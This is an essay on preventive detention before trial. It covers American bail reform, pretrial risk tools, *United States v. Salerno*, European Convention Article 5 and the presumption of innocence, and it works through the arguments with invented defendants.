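# Preventive detention before trial: its justification, the role of risk tools, and who answers for it

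## What detention before trial is and how risk tools came into it

Detention before trial means holding an accused person in custody between arrest and the end of the trial. It is usually called pretrial detention in the United States and remand in England. Courts order it mainly to make sure the accused comes to court, or to prevent crimes in the meantime. It is a kind of precautionary detention, which guards against something that may happen and does not punish a proven act. In much of the United States, the judge who decides on detention can now consult a risk tool, a statistical formula that turns facts about the accused into a score. The score estimates the chance of a new offence or of non-appearance, which means missing a required hearing for any reason. Non-appearance includes flight, a deliberate escape from justice, but also missing a hearing after mixing up the date.

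Ray Dolan, an invented defendant aged 24, stands before a judge in an American city the morning after his arrest. The prosecutor accuses him of robbery, alleging that he shoved a man outside a station and took the man's phone. Dolan denies it. He has one conviction for theft, from when he was 19, and he missed a court date two years ago. He lives with his sister, has about $400 in the bank and works shifts at a warehouse, where he will lose his job if he is gone for more than a few days.

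The judge can release Dolan on his own recognizance, meaning on his promise to come back. This is the natural starting point because the system presumes him innocent, and she needs little more than a reasonable belief that he will keep his word. She can also release him on conditions, such as a curfew, an electronic tag or an order to stay away from the man with the phone. Each condition takes away some of his liberty, so she needs to identify a risk it would reduce and a reason to think his promise alone would not be enough.

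Money bail is a sum that the accused deposits and loses if he fails to return to court. The fear of losing it is supposed to bring him back, but this cannot work if he is unable to raise the money. If the judge sets bail at $5,000, which Dolan does not have, he stays in jail unless a bail bondsman agrees to post it for a fee. He would be in jail because he is poor, without any finding that he is dangerous or likely to flee. The judge's last option is to order detention openly. She should then explain what she fears, why she thinks it likely enough, why nothing milder would prevent it, and why Dolan, who has not been convicted of this robbery, should be jailed as a precaution.

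She usually has to decide within days of the arrest, before either side has properly tested the evidence. She has the police account, a criminal record, a history of past court dates and whatever the lawyers can tell her about the man's life. The Vera Institute of Justice, a New York research and reform organisation, describes such hearings in *Putting Bail Reform into Practice*. Defence lawyers stressed that their clients had few convictions or missed court dates, and that they had jobs and local ties. The accused's ability to pay was raised, usually by the defence, in fewer than 40 per cent of the cases in which the judge set bail. Prosecutors treated ability to pay as a question of whether the sum fitted the charge. A judge could easily set Dolan's bail at $5,000 without hearing about the $400.

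### How many people courts hold

American local jails hold more than twice as many unconvicted people as convicted ones. The Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Jail Inmates in 2024* (Zeng, 2026) puts the unconvicted population at 450,700 in the middle of that year, or 68 per cent of everyone in jail. The share was 59 per cent in 2014, and it rose mostly because the number of convicted inmates fell from roughly 305,000 to 208,000. The total jail population fell by 12 per cent over the decade, but the unconvicted population hardly changed from its 2014 level of about 440,000 (59 per cent of that year's total).

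The "unconvicted" figure includes some inmates held for reasons other than a current charge, so not everyone it counts is in Dolan's position. The published averages for length of stay also don't separate convicted from unconvicted inmates. Zeng estimates an average stay of 31 days across all 7.9 million admissions in the year to June 2024, up from 25 days in 2015. Dolan would lose the job if held that long. Jail rates also differ widely by race, with 566 of every 100,000 black residents in jail, compared with 149 of every 100,000 white residents.

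*World Pre-trial/Remand Imprisonment List* (Fair and Walmsley, 2025) adds up national figures to a worldwide total of 3,086,686 people in pre-trial or remand imprisonment, about 32 per cent of all prisoners. The total excludes China, which publishes no number; a 2014 estimate suggests more than 200,000 there. The list's definition is wider than detention before trial in the strict sense, since it includes people convicted but not yet sentenced and people waiting for a final appeal. But national totals leave out some detainees in police cells.

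Rates of detention before trial vary widely between countries. The United States held 138 people per 100,000 residents in 2023, England and Wales 28 in 2025, and Germany 19 and Japan 5 in 2024. A high share of prisoners on remand doesn't always mean a high rate of detention. In India, nearly three quarters of prisoners were on remand, but they numbered only 27 per 100,000 residents. Crime and policing also differ between these countries, but the accused in America are unlikely to be nearly thirty times as risky as the accused in Japan, so some of the gap must come from what the law permits and what courts usually do.

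### Preventive, retributive and actuarial justice

Preventive justice is the use of state coercion to prevent future harm, and also the study of the principles that should limit it. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone called preventive justice "preferable in all respects to punishing justice" in the chapter of his *Commentaries* on the means of preventing offences. He was referring to a kind of bond. A justice of the peace who had probable grounds to suspect someone of future misbehaviour could make that person acknowledge a debt to the Crown, £100 for instance, usually with others standing surety. The debt was void if the person kept the peace and came to court on the appointed day. Otherwise, the Crown could sue for the money. The justice could demand a bond even if no crime had taken place, and Blackstone did not regard the demand as punishment, except perhaps for a man's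 imprudence in giving cause for alarm.

The terms of the bond already include both modern aims of detention, appearance in court and good behaviour. But the suspect in Blackstone's chapter goes home, owing a debt if he breaks those terms, while Dolan may be jailed. It would therefore take much more argument to extend the praise for sureties to custody.

The Oxford scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner took up that argument in their book *Preventive Justice* (2014). The University of Oxford's page on the *Preventive Justice Project*, which produced the book, expressly distances itself from Blackstone's claim, on the ground that one can accept that the state has a duty to protect people without preferring prevention to punishment across the board. The book covers detention before trial alongside police searches, counter-terrorism powers and public-health confinement, and looks for the safeguards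 that all of them need. Carvalho (2015) explains in *Review of Preventive Justice* that Ashworth and Zedner set the duty to protect beside a duty to respect individual rights, and worry that protection usually takes priority.

Carvalho also argues that the book essentially extends the principles of punishment to prevention, as if liberal criminal law were sound and only prevention needed reform. This criticism matters for bail because the presumption of innocence and the demand for strong proof both developed around the trial, so anyone who wants them to govern Dolan's first hearing has to show why they should apply there.

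Under retributive justice, the criminal process exists to find out whether a person committed a crime and to punish those who did. *Smart Justice?* (Wenzelburger, Yeung and Hartmann, 2025) traces this model to the legal scholar Herbert Packer, who described two versions of it in 1964. One emphasizes speed and efficiency in convicting the guilty. The other, which Packer compared to an obstacle course, places checks on the state at every stage to prevent mistakes and abuse. Holding Dolan so that his trial can take place is consistent with both versions, but holding him to prevent another robbery next month does not obviously fit either, since nobody can be guilty of a robbery that has not happened.

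Actuarial justice is the management of groups by statistical risk. The criminologists Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon described it in 1992 as a new logic in criminal justice, without endorsing it. An official who thinks this way asks which group Dolan belongs to, how often its members offend, and how to neutralise the risk most cheaply. Whether Dolan took the phone matters to the official mainly as data for estimating that risk.

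Wenzelburger and colleagues point out that in bail cases the preventive and actuarial models both tend to recommend detaining dangerous defendants and releasing the rest. Their reasons are quite different, though. Suppose Dolan poses little risk. The actuarial manager would release him because a jail bed costs too much, a reason that would weaken if beds became very cheap. Ashworth and Zedner would release him whatever a bed costs, because he has a right to liberty that only a significant risk of serious harm could override.

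### American bail reform in three steps

For most of American history, the only proper purpose of money bail was to ensure that the accused came to trial. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Stack v. Boyle* (1951) that bail set higher than that purpose requires is excessive. But when judges thought a defendant was dangerous, they often set bail they knew the person could not pay, and commercial bondsmen decided which of the other defendants were released. In 1960 Louis Schweitzer, a chemical engineer and philanthropist, learned that New York's jails were full of people facing minor charges who could not pay bail. According to the Vera Institute's *Status Report* (1991), the staff he hired found that courts used their power to release people on a promise to return in less than one per cent of cases.

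Schweitzer's foundation, which became the Vera Institute, began the Manhattan Bail Project in October 1961. According to *A Short History of Vera's Work on the Judicial Process* (2003), staff interviewed the accused about family in the city and length of employment, checked the answers with third parties, and converted them to a score. A higher score meant the person was less likely to abscond, and staff used it to recommend release to the judge. This work led to what Wenzelburger and colleagues describe as a 40-item "scale of rootlessness", probably one of the first risk tools for court appearance.

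Over three years, judges released more than 3,500 people on Vera's recommendation, and about 60 of them (1.7 per cent) failed to appear, according to the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors. According to Vera's own history, people released on a promise were twice as likely to appear as people released on bail. That is hard to reconcile with the first figure, because it would mean that about half of those on bail failed to appear. Vera had picked out people with strong ties, so the low rate shows that courts had been jailing many people who would have come back anyway, but not that people with weak ties would have fled.

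In 1964, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, the city's probation officers took over gathering facts about the accused and rating them. Vera's *Bail and parole jumping* reports that, among people released on a promise to return, 9.4 per cent of those the probation office had recommended missed court, compared with 19.3 per cent of those it had investigated and declined to recommend. The recommendation was clearly informative, but about four in five of the people released without one did not miss court, though judges had presumably kept in jail the ones they doubted most.

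Congress followed New York's example with the Bail Reform Act of 1966, under which federal courts were not to detain people needlessly because they were poor. Judges could now weigh family ties, work, criminal history and mental condition, but not dangerousness. A judge who looks closely at a person's history will find it hard to consider only whether that person will return to court. Wenzelburger and colleagues think the Act opened the way to what came next by giving courts more facts to consider.

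In 1970, at the urging of the Nixon administration, Congress let judges in the District of Columbia detain some people as dangerous. The law's list of "dangerous" crimes included robbery, the charge against Dolan. The accused had a right to a hearing and a lawyer. Allen and Laudan quote two prominent opponents of the idea. Senator Sam Ervin thought it perverted the historic purpose of bail, and the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe thought it would weaken the Constitution as a restraint on government.

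The Bail Reform Act of 1984 allowed federal judges to consider dangerousness when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They could release him on a promise or an unsecured bond, release him on conditions, hold him temporarily, or detain him until trial to protect any person or the community. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), and many states passed similar laws. The number of people detained before trial rose steeply after 1983 and kept rising for more than twenty years. It is difficult to say how much of this increase came from allowing detention for dangerousness, since the federal Act applied only to federal cases and both federal and state politicians were competing to look tough on crime. Meanwhile, judges used risk scales less at bail hearings and mostly relied on their own judgment of who was dangerous.

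Jail crowding and its cost brought the scales back. By the 2010s officials had large databases of arrests and court records, and better statistical methods for analyzing them. Reformers in both parties hoped that a formula could identify the few people who were really dangerous so that courts could release everyone else. Wenzelburger and colleagues, citing work from 2018, report that it was still unknown whether the tools reduced detention. Critics also objected to biased data and to scores that combined flight risk with danger.

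The law had not changed much since the 1980s, but the aim of prediction had. Vera's staff measured community ties to persuade judges to release poor people, and they were predicting missed hearings. Designers of the newer tools mostly predict new crimes. In 1961 an interviewer would have telephoned Dolan's sister, while a judge today may have an estimate of how often people with a record like his are arrested again. The judge can use such a score to justify holding someone as well as releasing him. Supporters still promise fewer people in jail, as they did in the 1960s, but they now also promise public safety, which was not part of the original scheme.

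### What a detention order has to answer

If the judge wants to detain Dolan and justify it to him, she and the lawmakers whose laws she applies need to settle the following questions. Most of the later ones make little sense until the earlier ones are answered.

1. What is the detention for? Securing his appearance and preventing crime are different purposes, and call for different evidence.
2. Why may the state detain Dolan, and not some other person who is just as risky but whom nobody has accused?
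3. Is the robbery charge enough by itself, or must there be an individual assessment, a decision on his own circumstances at a hearing where he can contest the claim of risk?
4. How likely is the feared event, and how far can anyone trust the estimate?
5. May statistics about people who resemble Dolan count against him?
6. How high must the risk be before detention is permissible? This level is the threshold.
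7. Would a milder measure do, and if not, what limits apply to the detention that remains?
8. If there is a score, what should the judge do with it, and does it make her order any more legitimate?
9. Who answers for the result: the lawmakers, the designers of the tool, the agency that runs it, or the judge who signs the order?

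## Deciding what detention before trial may be used for

The judge may be worried about Ray Dolan for three reasons. He might not come back for his trial. He might threaten the main witness against him, who says Dolan took his phone. Or he might rob somebody else while the case is pending. Jail would help with all three, so she can easily order detention without deciding which one she is acting on.

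She needs to decide, though, because the purpose determines what the prosecutor has to prove. In federal courts, prosecutors must prove danger by clear and convincing evidence, but they can prove a risk of flight by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). *Pretrial Detention by a Preponderance* (Lessnick, 2022) argues that Congress meant the higher standard to cover both, and that the lower one is constitutionally doubtful. The gap gives a prosecutor with weak evidence of danger a reason to argue flight risk instead. *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness* (Gouldin, 2016) adds that judges who assess the two risks together may overestimate both.

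### Protecting the trial and protecting the public

The state has accused Dolan of robbery and needs to be able to try him. A court cannot properly decide whether he took the phone if he has disappeared or frightened the victim into silence. Detaining him to prevent either protects the trial. Another robbery would be terrible for its victim, but the court could still try Dolan for the first one, so detaining him to prevent another is general crime control. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, took this view in 1986. It accepted that judges could detain people who were likely to flee or intimidate witnesses, but it thought that criminal law holds people to account for what they have done, not for what officials expect them to do.

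Supporters of preventive detention reply that the state's duty to protect people from violence continues between arrest and trial. If Dolan robs someone next month, the victim is hurt just as badly whether or not Dolan is on bail. Even Justice John Paul Stevens, who thought the federal law on detaining dangerous defendants was unconstitutional, found it hard to accept that the state could never detain a person who was virtually certain to kill a group of innocent people in the immediate future.

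Stevens's concession seems right, so prevention can't be ruled out altogether. But the duty to protect would be just as good a reason to jail an equally dangerous man whom nobody has accused. The need to protect the trial would not justify jailing him, because only an accused person has a trial to miss or spoil.

Both arguments cover protecting witnesses, because threatening a witness is a new crime and also interferes with the trial. Detaining someone for this reason still requires evidence. Justice Thurgood Marshall contrasted mere speculation about tampering with a 1962 case in which a witness had received more than 200 intimidating phone calls and been severely beaten. Nobody has suggested that Dolan has tried to contact the man with the phone.

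### Flight and missed hearings

Securing attendance, which looks like the least controversial purpose of detention, involves very different kinds of behaviour. Gouldin, in *Defining Flight Risk* (2018), reserves the term "true flight" for people who leave the jurisdiction. Those she calls local absconders stay in the area but deliberately and persistently hide from the court. A third group misses court because they forget the date, fall ill, have no childcare or transport, or don't understand what the court requires. Gouldin calls these absences "low-cost" because courts can often prevent them, and can get the person back without much trouble. She includes the man who knowingly skips a hearing to keep his job, since he is not trying to escape justice.

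Most people who miss court come back. Gouldin cites federal statistics for 2009 on felony defendants released in large urban counties. About 83 per cent attended every hearing, 13 per cent missed at least one but returned within a year, and 3 per cent were still missing after a year. Not all of that last group had fled, because it included anyone who stayed away that long, even people who never left town and whom the police may not have looked for. The figures don't show how many of the defendants judges kept in jail would have fled.

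Jail would have brought all of these people to court, but it would have prevented very different things. Jailing a man who is about to leave the country may save the trial, while jailing one who would have mixed up his dates saves the court a delay. Gouldin mentions a study of people who missed court after receiving a citation instead of being arrested. Courts resolved more than half of those absences by postponing the case for a week and telling the person the new date. A week's delay hardly seems to justify weeks or months in jail, particularly if a reminder would have prevented it.

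So the judge should ask why Dolan missed court two years ago and how he would flee now. If he confused the date and came in when someone called him, the episode is weak evidence that he would run from a robbery charge, whereas six months spent avoiding the police would be much stronger evidence. Leaving usually takes money, which is why Gouldin expects true flight to be more common among wealthier defendants. Dolan has $400 and lives with his sister. If he did leave, the authorities might not pay to bring him back, since many American jurisdictions stop pursuing people who travel far enough, particularly when the charge is minor. In such cases, the court is jailing people to prevent flight that the authorities would not spend much to reverse.

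American law mostly does not make these distinctions. Judges commonly use "flight risk" for every kind of non-appearance, and the risk tools that Gouldin examined estimate the risk of missed hearings without distinguishing flight from other absences. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *High stakes mistakes*, only three states treat people differently depending on whether they have left the state. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform organisation, wants judges at first bail hearings to ask about "willful flight" instead, and points to Illinois's recent reform as a way forward.

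People other than the accused also miss court. *Systemic Failure to Appear in Court* (Graef, Mayson and colleagues, 2024) studied ten years of data from Philadelphia. APPR's *Showing Up for Court*, an interview with two of the researchers, gives the rate of failure to appear as 19 per cent for the accused and 53 per cent for police, lawyers, victims and witnesses combined. A missing police officer can also ruin a hearing, but nobody proposes jailing officers until they testify. Unlike officers, the accused have a motive to stay away, which is a good reason to worry about defendants who are trying to avoid trial, but not about those who forgot. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2024), Gouldin goes further and questions whether courts should expect perfect attendance, since they often end up enforcing compliance for its own sake.

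### *United States v. Salerno*

The leading American decision on detention to prevent crime is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Prosecutors had charged Anthony Salerno, the alleged boss of the Genovese crime family, and Vincent Cafaro, an alleged captain, with 35 acts of racketeering. They offered wiretap evidence of violent conspiracies and two witnesses who would link Salerno to murder plots. A trial judge detained both men as dangerous under the Bail Reform Act of 1984. The Second Circuit reversed, finding a breach of the Constitution's guarantee of due process, but the Supreme Court upheld the Act six to three.

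Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, first asked whether this detention is punishment, which the state may not impose before a conviction. Under the Court's test, a restriction counts as regulation if Congress did not expressly intend to punish and the restriction is rationally connected to some other purpose and not excessive for it. Rehnquist found that Congress wanted to stop people from committing crimes while on release. He thought detention was not excessive for this purpose because the Act limited it to serious charges and required a prompt hearing. Another statute, the Speedy Trial Act, limited how long it could last, and jails had to keep detainees apart from convicts where practicable.

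The defendants also argued that due process is a "wall" against such detention, whatever the government's interest. Rehnquist accepted a general rule against detaining people before a judgment of guilt, but pointed to many exceptions. The Court had allowed the government to hold enemy aliens in wartime, dangerous immigrants awaiting deportation, dangerous people with mental illness, and juveniles awaiting trial. The Court could therefore weigh public safety against liberty here too.

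Rehnquist relied heavily on the Act's safeguards in striking that balance. The government had to show probable cause for the original charge. It then had to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that no conditions of release could reasonably assure the safety of other people. The accused could have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's. The judge had to consider factors listed in the statute and give written reasons, and the accused could appeal at once.

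The remaining argument rested on the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive bail. The defendants read *Stack v. Boyle* (1951) to mean that courts setting bail may consider only the risk of flight. Rehnquist replied that whether bail is excessive depends on the interest the government is pursuing, and that the Amendment does not limit that interest to preventing flight.

*Salerno* settled less about detention for dangerousness than people often suggest when they cite it. The defendants challenged the Act as a whole, so they had to show that no one could ever be lawfully detained under it, and the Court needed only to find that some people could. Rehnquist also left open how long detention can last before it becomes punishment. The decision therefore supports detaining some people as dangerous after a hearing like Salerno's, but it gives much less support to jailing Dolan after a few minutes'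 review of the police account.

In his dissent, which Justice William Brennan joined, Marshall attacked the distinction between regulation and punishment. He imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime, much of it at night, and imposing a dusk-to-dawn curfew on all of them. Because the curfew's purpose would be safety, the majority's reasoning would make it regulation. This is not quite fair to Rehnquist, who could say that such a curfew would be excessive. But then whether a measure counts as punishment depends on how much liberty one is willing to give up for safety, which the two sides already disagreed about.

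I find Marshall's argument about acquittal stronger.

Suppose the government detains a defendant before trial by proving that he is dangerous, and a jury then acquits him. The government must release him, because otherwise it would be imprisoning him for crimes he has not committed. Yet the law presumed him just as innocent before the trial. The only difference is that he then faced an untested charge, so the government must have been using that charge as evidence that he would commit some other crime.

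A defender of the Act can answer that the charge rested on probable cause, and that an acquittal removes it. Marshall accepted that probable cause allows the state to try the accused, and therefore to stop him from escaping or obstructing the trial. He denied that it gives the state any further power over what the accused might do to the public at large. He also noted that the government had insisted Cafaro was too dangerous to release, but agreed to release him once he became an informant.

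### The grounds in Article 5

Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights lists the cases in which a state may take away someone's liberty. In *Liberty and Its Exceptions*, Graham (2023) describes an "exhaustive justification principle" as central to how judges understand the article. A government must show that the detention falls under one of the listed cases, and cannot simply argue, as the American government did in *Salerno*, that its interest outweighs the prisoner's.

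The list limits courts less than this suggests. A court must have a reasonable suspicion that the person committed an offence, and a further reason to detain them. Fair Trials' *Improving Judicial Assessment of Flight Risk* (2024) takes the four accepted reasons from the Strasbourg court's judgment in *Piruzyan v. Armenia*: that the accused would fail to appear, interfere with the administration of justice, commit further offences, or cause public disorder. European judges may therefore detain a suspect to prevent crime, as American judges may. The public disorder ground is arguably even broader, because the disorder may come from other people's anger about the alleged offence.

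The European Court of Human Rights is much stricter when there is no criminal case. In its guide to Article 5, the court rules out a general policy of detaining people whom the authorities think dangerous. Officials must be trying to prevent a "concrete and specific offence", with a particular place, time and victim, as when Danish police briefly held football supporters to stop a fight. A general fear that Dolan will rob someone could not justify holding him if nobody suspected him of a crime, but it can count against him once there is a reasonable suspicion about the phone.

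The Strasbourg case law on flight risk is more demanding than much American practice. Judges cannot infer the risk from the likely sentence alone, and must look at the person's character, home, work, assets and family ties. Before detaining someone for missing a summons, the authorities should check that he had proper notice and has absconded. Fair Trials explains that when fear of flight is the only reason left for detention, the court must release an accused person who can give adequate guarantees of returning. Dolan could not deposit much money, but he could report regularly to a police station.

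Article 18 of the Convention also forbids governments from using a permitted ground as cover for another purpose. Solicitors Journal's *Tuğluk v Türkiye* reports that the court found a violation in the detention of Aysel Tuğluk, a Kurdish opposition politician, because the authorities lacked reasonable suspicion and had an ulterior political motive.

### What the presumption of innocence allows

Both sides in these disputes appeal to the presumption of innocence, but they often mean different things by it. In *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, Ferzan (2014) surveys the many ways scholars use the phrase and suspects that their arguments often really rest on other moral assumptions.

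On the narrowest reading, the presumption of innocence is a rule of proof at trial. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and jurors must start from the position that they have seen no proof yet. They need not believe that the accused is innocent, since the police had a reason to arrest him. The Justice Department took this view when it defended the Bail Reform Act of 1966, according to a legal scholar whom Wenzelburger and colleagues quote. On this reading, the presumption permits detention for any of the three purposes, and any limits have to come from elsewhere, such as the right to liberty or due process.

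A broader reading of the presumption bars officials from treating the accused as guilty before a conviction. The Strasbourg court has applied it this way, finding violations when senior French police officers told the press that a suspect was an accomplice to murder and when a Dutch court confiscated a man's assets over thefts he had been acquitted of. Detaining Dolan to make sure he attends trial is compatible with this reading, since an innocent man might also run from a robbery charge. So is detaining him to protect a witness, if he has made threats.

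Detention to prevent another robbery is harder to justify. If the judge reasons that Dolan robbed one man and will therefore rob another, she has already decided the question the trial is meant to settle. For this reason, the American legal scholar Shima Baradaran would exclude both the charge and future dangerousness from bail decisions. The German scholar Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg would allow preventive detention if it is not punitive, if innocent people could equally be subject to it, and if the state compensates those it later acquits. On his view, the judge might rely on evidence of danger that does not depend on Dolan having taken the phone. His theft conviction at 19 would qualify, though it is very weak evidence that he will rob someone in the next few months.

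On the broadest reading, the presumption of innocence is part of the civic trust that a state owes its citizens. Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, defends a view of this kind, and Ferzan credits him with an account that covers trials, detention and police investigations together. If the state owes Dolan trust, it should presume both that he obeyed the law last week and that he will obey it next month. A forecast based on his age and record would not be enough to jail him. But the same trust should extend to his promise to come back to court, so this reading also makes detention for flight risk harder to justify. It most naturally permits detention when someone has given the state a reason to withdraw its trust, for instance by buying a plane ticket under a false name or threatening a witness.

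Ferzan surveys the objections to preventive detention and thinks two remain. The first is that criminal law has priority in deciding blame. If a bail judge relies on the accused having committed the charged offence, a higher standard of proof at the hearing would not answer the objection, because only the trial should settle whether the accused committed it. Ferzan limits this objection to cases in which the state has begun criminal proceedings. She sees nothing wrong, for example, with a financial regulator pursuing fraud through a civil process. The objection applies to Dolan, who faces criminal proceedings. Ferzan also thinks current American practice on detention before trial conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

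Her other objection is that the state may owe people similar procedural protections whenever it coerces them, whether or not it calls the coercion punishment. She tests this on her own proposal for restraining people who have taken steps towards a crime, and tentatively prefers to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because the state has far greater resources than the individual and public fear pushes it to overreact. She also sees reasons for the lower standard of clear and convincing evidence, since wrongly restraining someone seems to her less bad than wrongly convicting him, and wrongly leaving him free may allow a serious harm.

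Ferzan did not design that proposal for bail hearings, and she wants proof of an intention and an act, not a forecast. But if her reasoning is even roughly right, it counts against the federal rule on flight. Under that rule, a judge can jail a person for months on a finding that is only more likely than not to be true, and the person loses the same liberty whether the judge calls the risk flight or danger.

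## Justifying the detention of an accused person rather than anyone equally risky

Carl Webb, also invented, served a sentence for assault some years ago, and nobody has accused him of anything since. Suppose that, by the best available estimate, Webb and Ray Dolan are equally likely to commit a violent crime in the next six months. If the judge may jail Dolan to prevent that crime, it is hard to see why the state may not jail Webb too.

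Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), asks what justifies detaining an accused person under American bail law but not someone equally risky who has not been accused. The question concerns only detention to prevent unrelated crimes, such as another robbery, because Webb, who is not accused, has no trial to miss or interfere with.

The judge's estimate of Dolan's risk already includes the robbery charge, which Mayson accepts that a judge can treat as evidence of risk. Webb faces no charge, but his assault conviction brings his estimated risk to the same figure. Anyone who wants to detain only Dolan therefore needs a reason other than risk.

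Mayson imagines a state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits its motor vehicle office and briefly jails anyone with at least a 16 per cent chance of arrest in the next six months. That is the figure for defendants whom Florida's pretrial tool classes as high risk. Most people would find jailing these visitors outrageous. In 1970, Laurence Tribe similarly called it arbitrary to imprison a man awaiting trial and leave an equally dangerous man alone.

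American law sometimes detains people as a precaution even when they face no charge, so a general rule against doing so can't justify detaining an accused person but not someone equally risky. Klein and Wittes (2011) call the supposed rule against preventive detention a myth, and point to a wide range of detention powers in federal law and in all fifty states. Mayson's examples include the commitment of dangerous people with mental illness, quarantine, and the detention of suspected terrorists. But these powers cover particular groups, and Webb doesn't belong to any of them.

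### Weighing the harms

The simplest case for detaining Dolan is that his detention would prevent more harm than it causes. If that justifies detaining him, the state should probably detain Webb too, since that would prevent just as much harm. The only reason Mayson finds for detaining Dolan rather than Webb is that the police have already arrested Dolan, whereas they would have to go and get Webb.

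She calculates how much this matters for ten people who each have a 10 per cent chance of committing an aggravated assault. Detaining all ten should prevent one assault, which saves about $120,000 on the estimate she uses. If they are all awaiting trial, detaining them costs $403,000. If none of them is, the police must also arrest them, which she generously prices at $900 each, bringing the total to $412,000. Neither group is worth detaining at that level of risk. Detention breaks even when each accused person has a 33.64 per cent chance of committing the assault, or when each of the others has a 34.39 per cent chance. The cost of arrest would therefore justify treating Dolan and Webb differently only if their risk fell between those two figures, which are less than one percentage point apart, and no risk tool is that precise.

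These figures are rough and almost certainly undervalue liberty. They rely on a study that used defendants' decisions about posting bail to infer that they valued 90 days of freedom at an average of $1,050, or less than $12 a day. People who can't raise much money will seem to put a low price on their freedom. A higher value would raise both break-even points equally and leave the gap between Dolan and Webb unchanged.

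Some writers argue that detention harms the accused less because courts deduct it from any later sentence. Mayson calculates that this could apply to only about 6 per cent of defendants, since most cases are misdemeanours and most felony defendants do not go to prison. The deduction does not help Dolan if the jury acquits him. A better argument is that Dolan's trial will eventually end his detention, while officials might keep finding reasons to hold Webb. But trials can take years, and lawmakers could put a fixed limit on both detentions.

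People in jail sometimes plead guilty to get out, a risk that Dolan would face in detention but Webb would not, because Webb has not been charged. In a study of Harris County, Texas, Mayson and two colleagues estimated that about 17 per cent of the detained misdemeanour defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if they had been released. So weighing the harms might allow the state to detain both men or neither, but it gives little support to detaining only the one awaiting trial.

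### The parity argument

Mayson concludes that the state has no more authority to detain an accused person as dangerous than to detain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. She calls this parity of preventive authority. Parity would still allow the state to detain only Dolan if it could justifiably detain both men. But the state could not justify jailing Dolan for a level of risk that would not justify jailing Webb.

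Mayson finds some support in the law on searches. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. An arrest lets officers look for weapons and protect evidence, but it does not otherwise remove the person's right to privacy. Mayson infers that the state gets extra power over accused people only where the criminal proceedings require it, which would not include preventing an unrelated robbery. Her reading fits the Court's reasoning better than its results. A year earlier, the Court had let police take DNA from people arrested for serious crimes, reasoning that this helped identify them. Mayson, like the dissenting justices, thinks the real purpose was to solve other crimes.

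Ronald Allen and Larry Laudan argue for treating Dolan differently because the state already has him in custody. If it releases him and he robs someone, they say, it is directly responsible. Mayson replies with the example of a nurse who is released from quarantine and commits an assault a week later. We would not blame the health officials for releasing her, because they had no right to keep her. Likewise, the judge is to blame for releasing Dolan only if she had the right to hold him, which is what Allen and Laudan need to show.

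A more plausible version is that Dolan's arrest has alerted the state that he is dangerous. But an official with access to criminal records could easily find Webb as well. And even if the state has a special duty to prevent crimes by people it has arrested, that duty does not make every means of prevention permissible, and the state might have to fulfil it by offering Dolan support or supervision.

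Mayson thinks that anyone who wants a lower standard for the accused should have to justify it, though she does not claim to have proved parity. One danger is that lawmakers might accept parity and start jailing people like Webb. She considers this unlikely, and suggests that a rule covering everyone is harder to abuse because voters would have to live under it themselves. But she also expects that only people with a record of violence would be risky enough to detain. Most voters have no such record, so they may not worry much about a rule that would jail Webb.

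### Forfeiture and lost status

Perhaps Dolan has lost a protection that Webb still has. Ferzan compares two threats to explain how someone can lose such a protection. In one case, an aggressor points a gun at you and says he is going to kill you. In the other, you are at the bottom of a well and your enemy pushes an innocent man down on top of you. The innocent man will survive the fall, but you will die unless you destroy him with a ray gun. It may be permissible to kill either man, but only the aggressor has no right to complain, because he gave up his right not to be stopped when he chose to threaten you.

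Ferzan thinks the state can restrain a person, but it must show that he intends to cause harm, or is willing to risk it without justification, and that he has acted on that state of mind. The restraint should target the particular crime he has in mind and end when he gives up the plan. She mostly discusses supervision, such as limits on where he goes and whom he meets.

This account might allow the state to restrain Webb more readily than Dolan. If Webb decides to rob a shopkeeper, buys a mask and starts following the man home, the police can stop Webb because of what he is doing. Dolan's alleged attack ended when the phone changed hands. If he is guilty, he deserves punishment, but that attack doesn't mean he has begun to attack anyone else.

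Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, relies on conviction instead. Respect for a person's autonomy ordinarily protects him from long-term preventive detention, but Walen argues that someone convicted of a crime can lose that protection for a time as part of his punishment. The robbery charge can't remove Dolan's protection, because no court has convicted him of it. His theft conviction at 19 seems too minor to do so, and Webb's assault conviction is more serious. On this view too, Webb seems more open to preventive detention than Dolan.

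Walen defends some short-term detention before trial, but for a different reason. In a passage that Mayson quotes, he says that the burden is "not too great" and that the state may ask people to make fairly small sacrifices for the general welfare. This is a version of the balance of harms, and it would also allow the state to ask the same sacrifice of Webb.

The legal scholar Albert Alschuler comes closer to justifying the detention of someone awaiting trial. Mayson reports his view that detention may be justified if a court concludes, on the best evidence it has, that the defendant abused his freedom by committing a serious crime. This distinguishes Dolan from Webb, but it makes Dolan's guilt part of the justification before anyone has proved it. Fewer than 70 per cent of felony arrests in the United States end in conviction. The presumption of innocence matters here even on a fairly narrow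 reading, since the judge would be both estimating Dolan's risk and telling him that he has less right to his liberty because he probably robbed someone.

Mayson does not think this objection is decisive. Someone could argue that a few weeks in jail require less certainty than a conviction. But anyone who argues this would have to say which crimes count, how strong the proof must be and how much detention each crime permits. If a murder charge allows more detention than a shoplifting charge, for example, a court might have to release an accused shoplifter who is more dangerous than the alleged murderer it keeps in jail.

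The fact that everyone knows detention can follow a charge doesn't justify detaining the accused either. The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought the state could fairly impose known consequences on people who chose to break the law. Dolan made that choice if he took the phone, but if the victim picked out the wrong man, Dolan chose neither to break the law nor to be accused.

### Duties of the accused as a citizen

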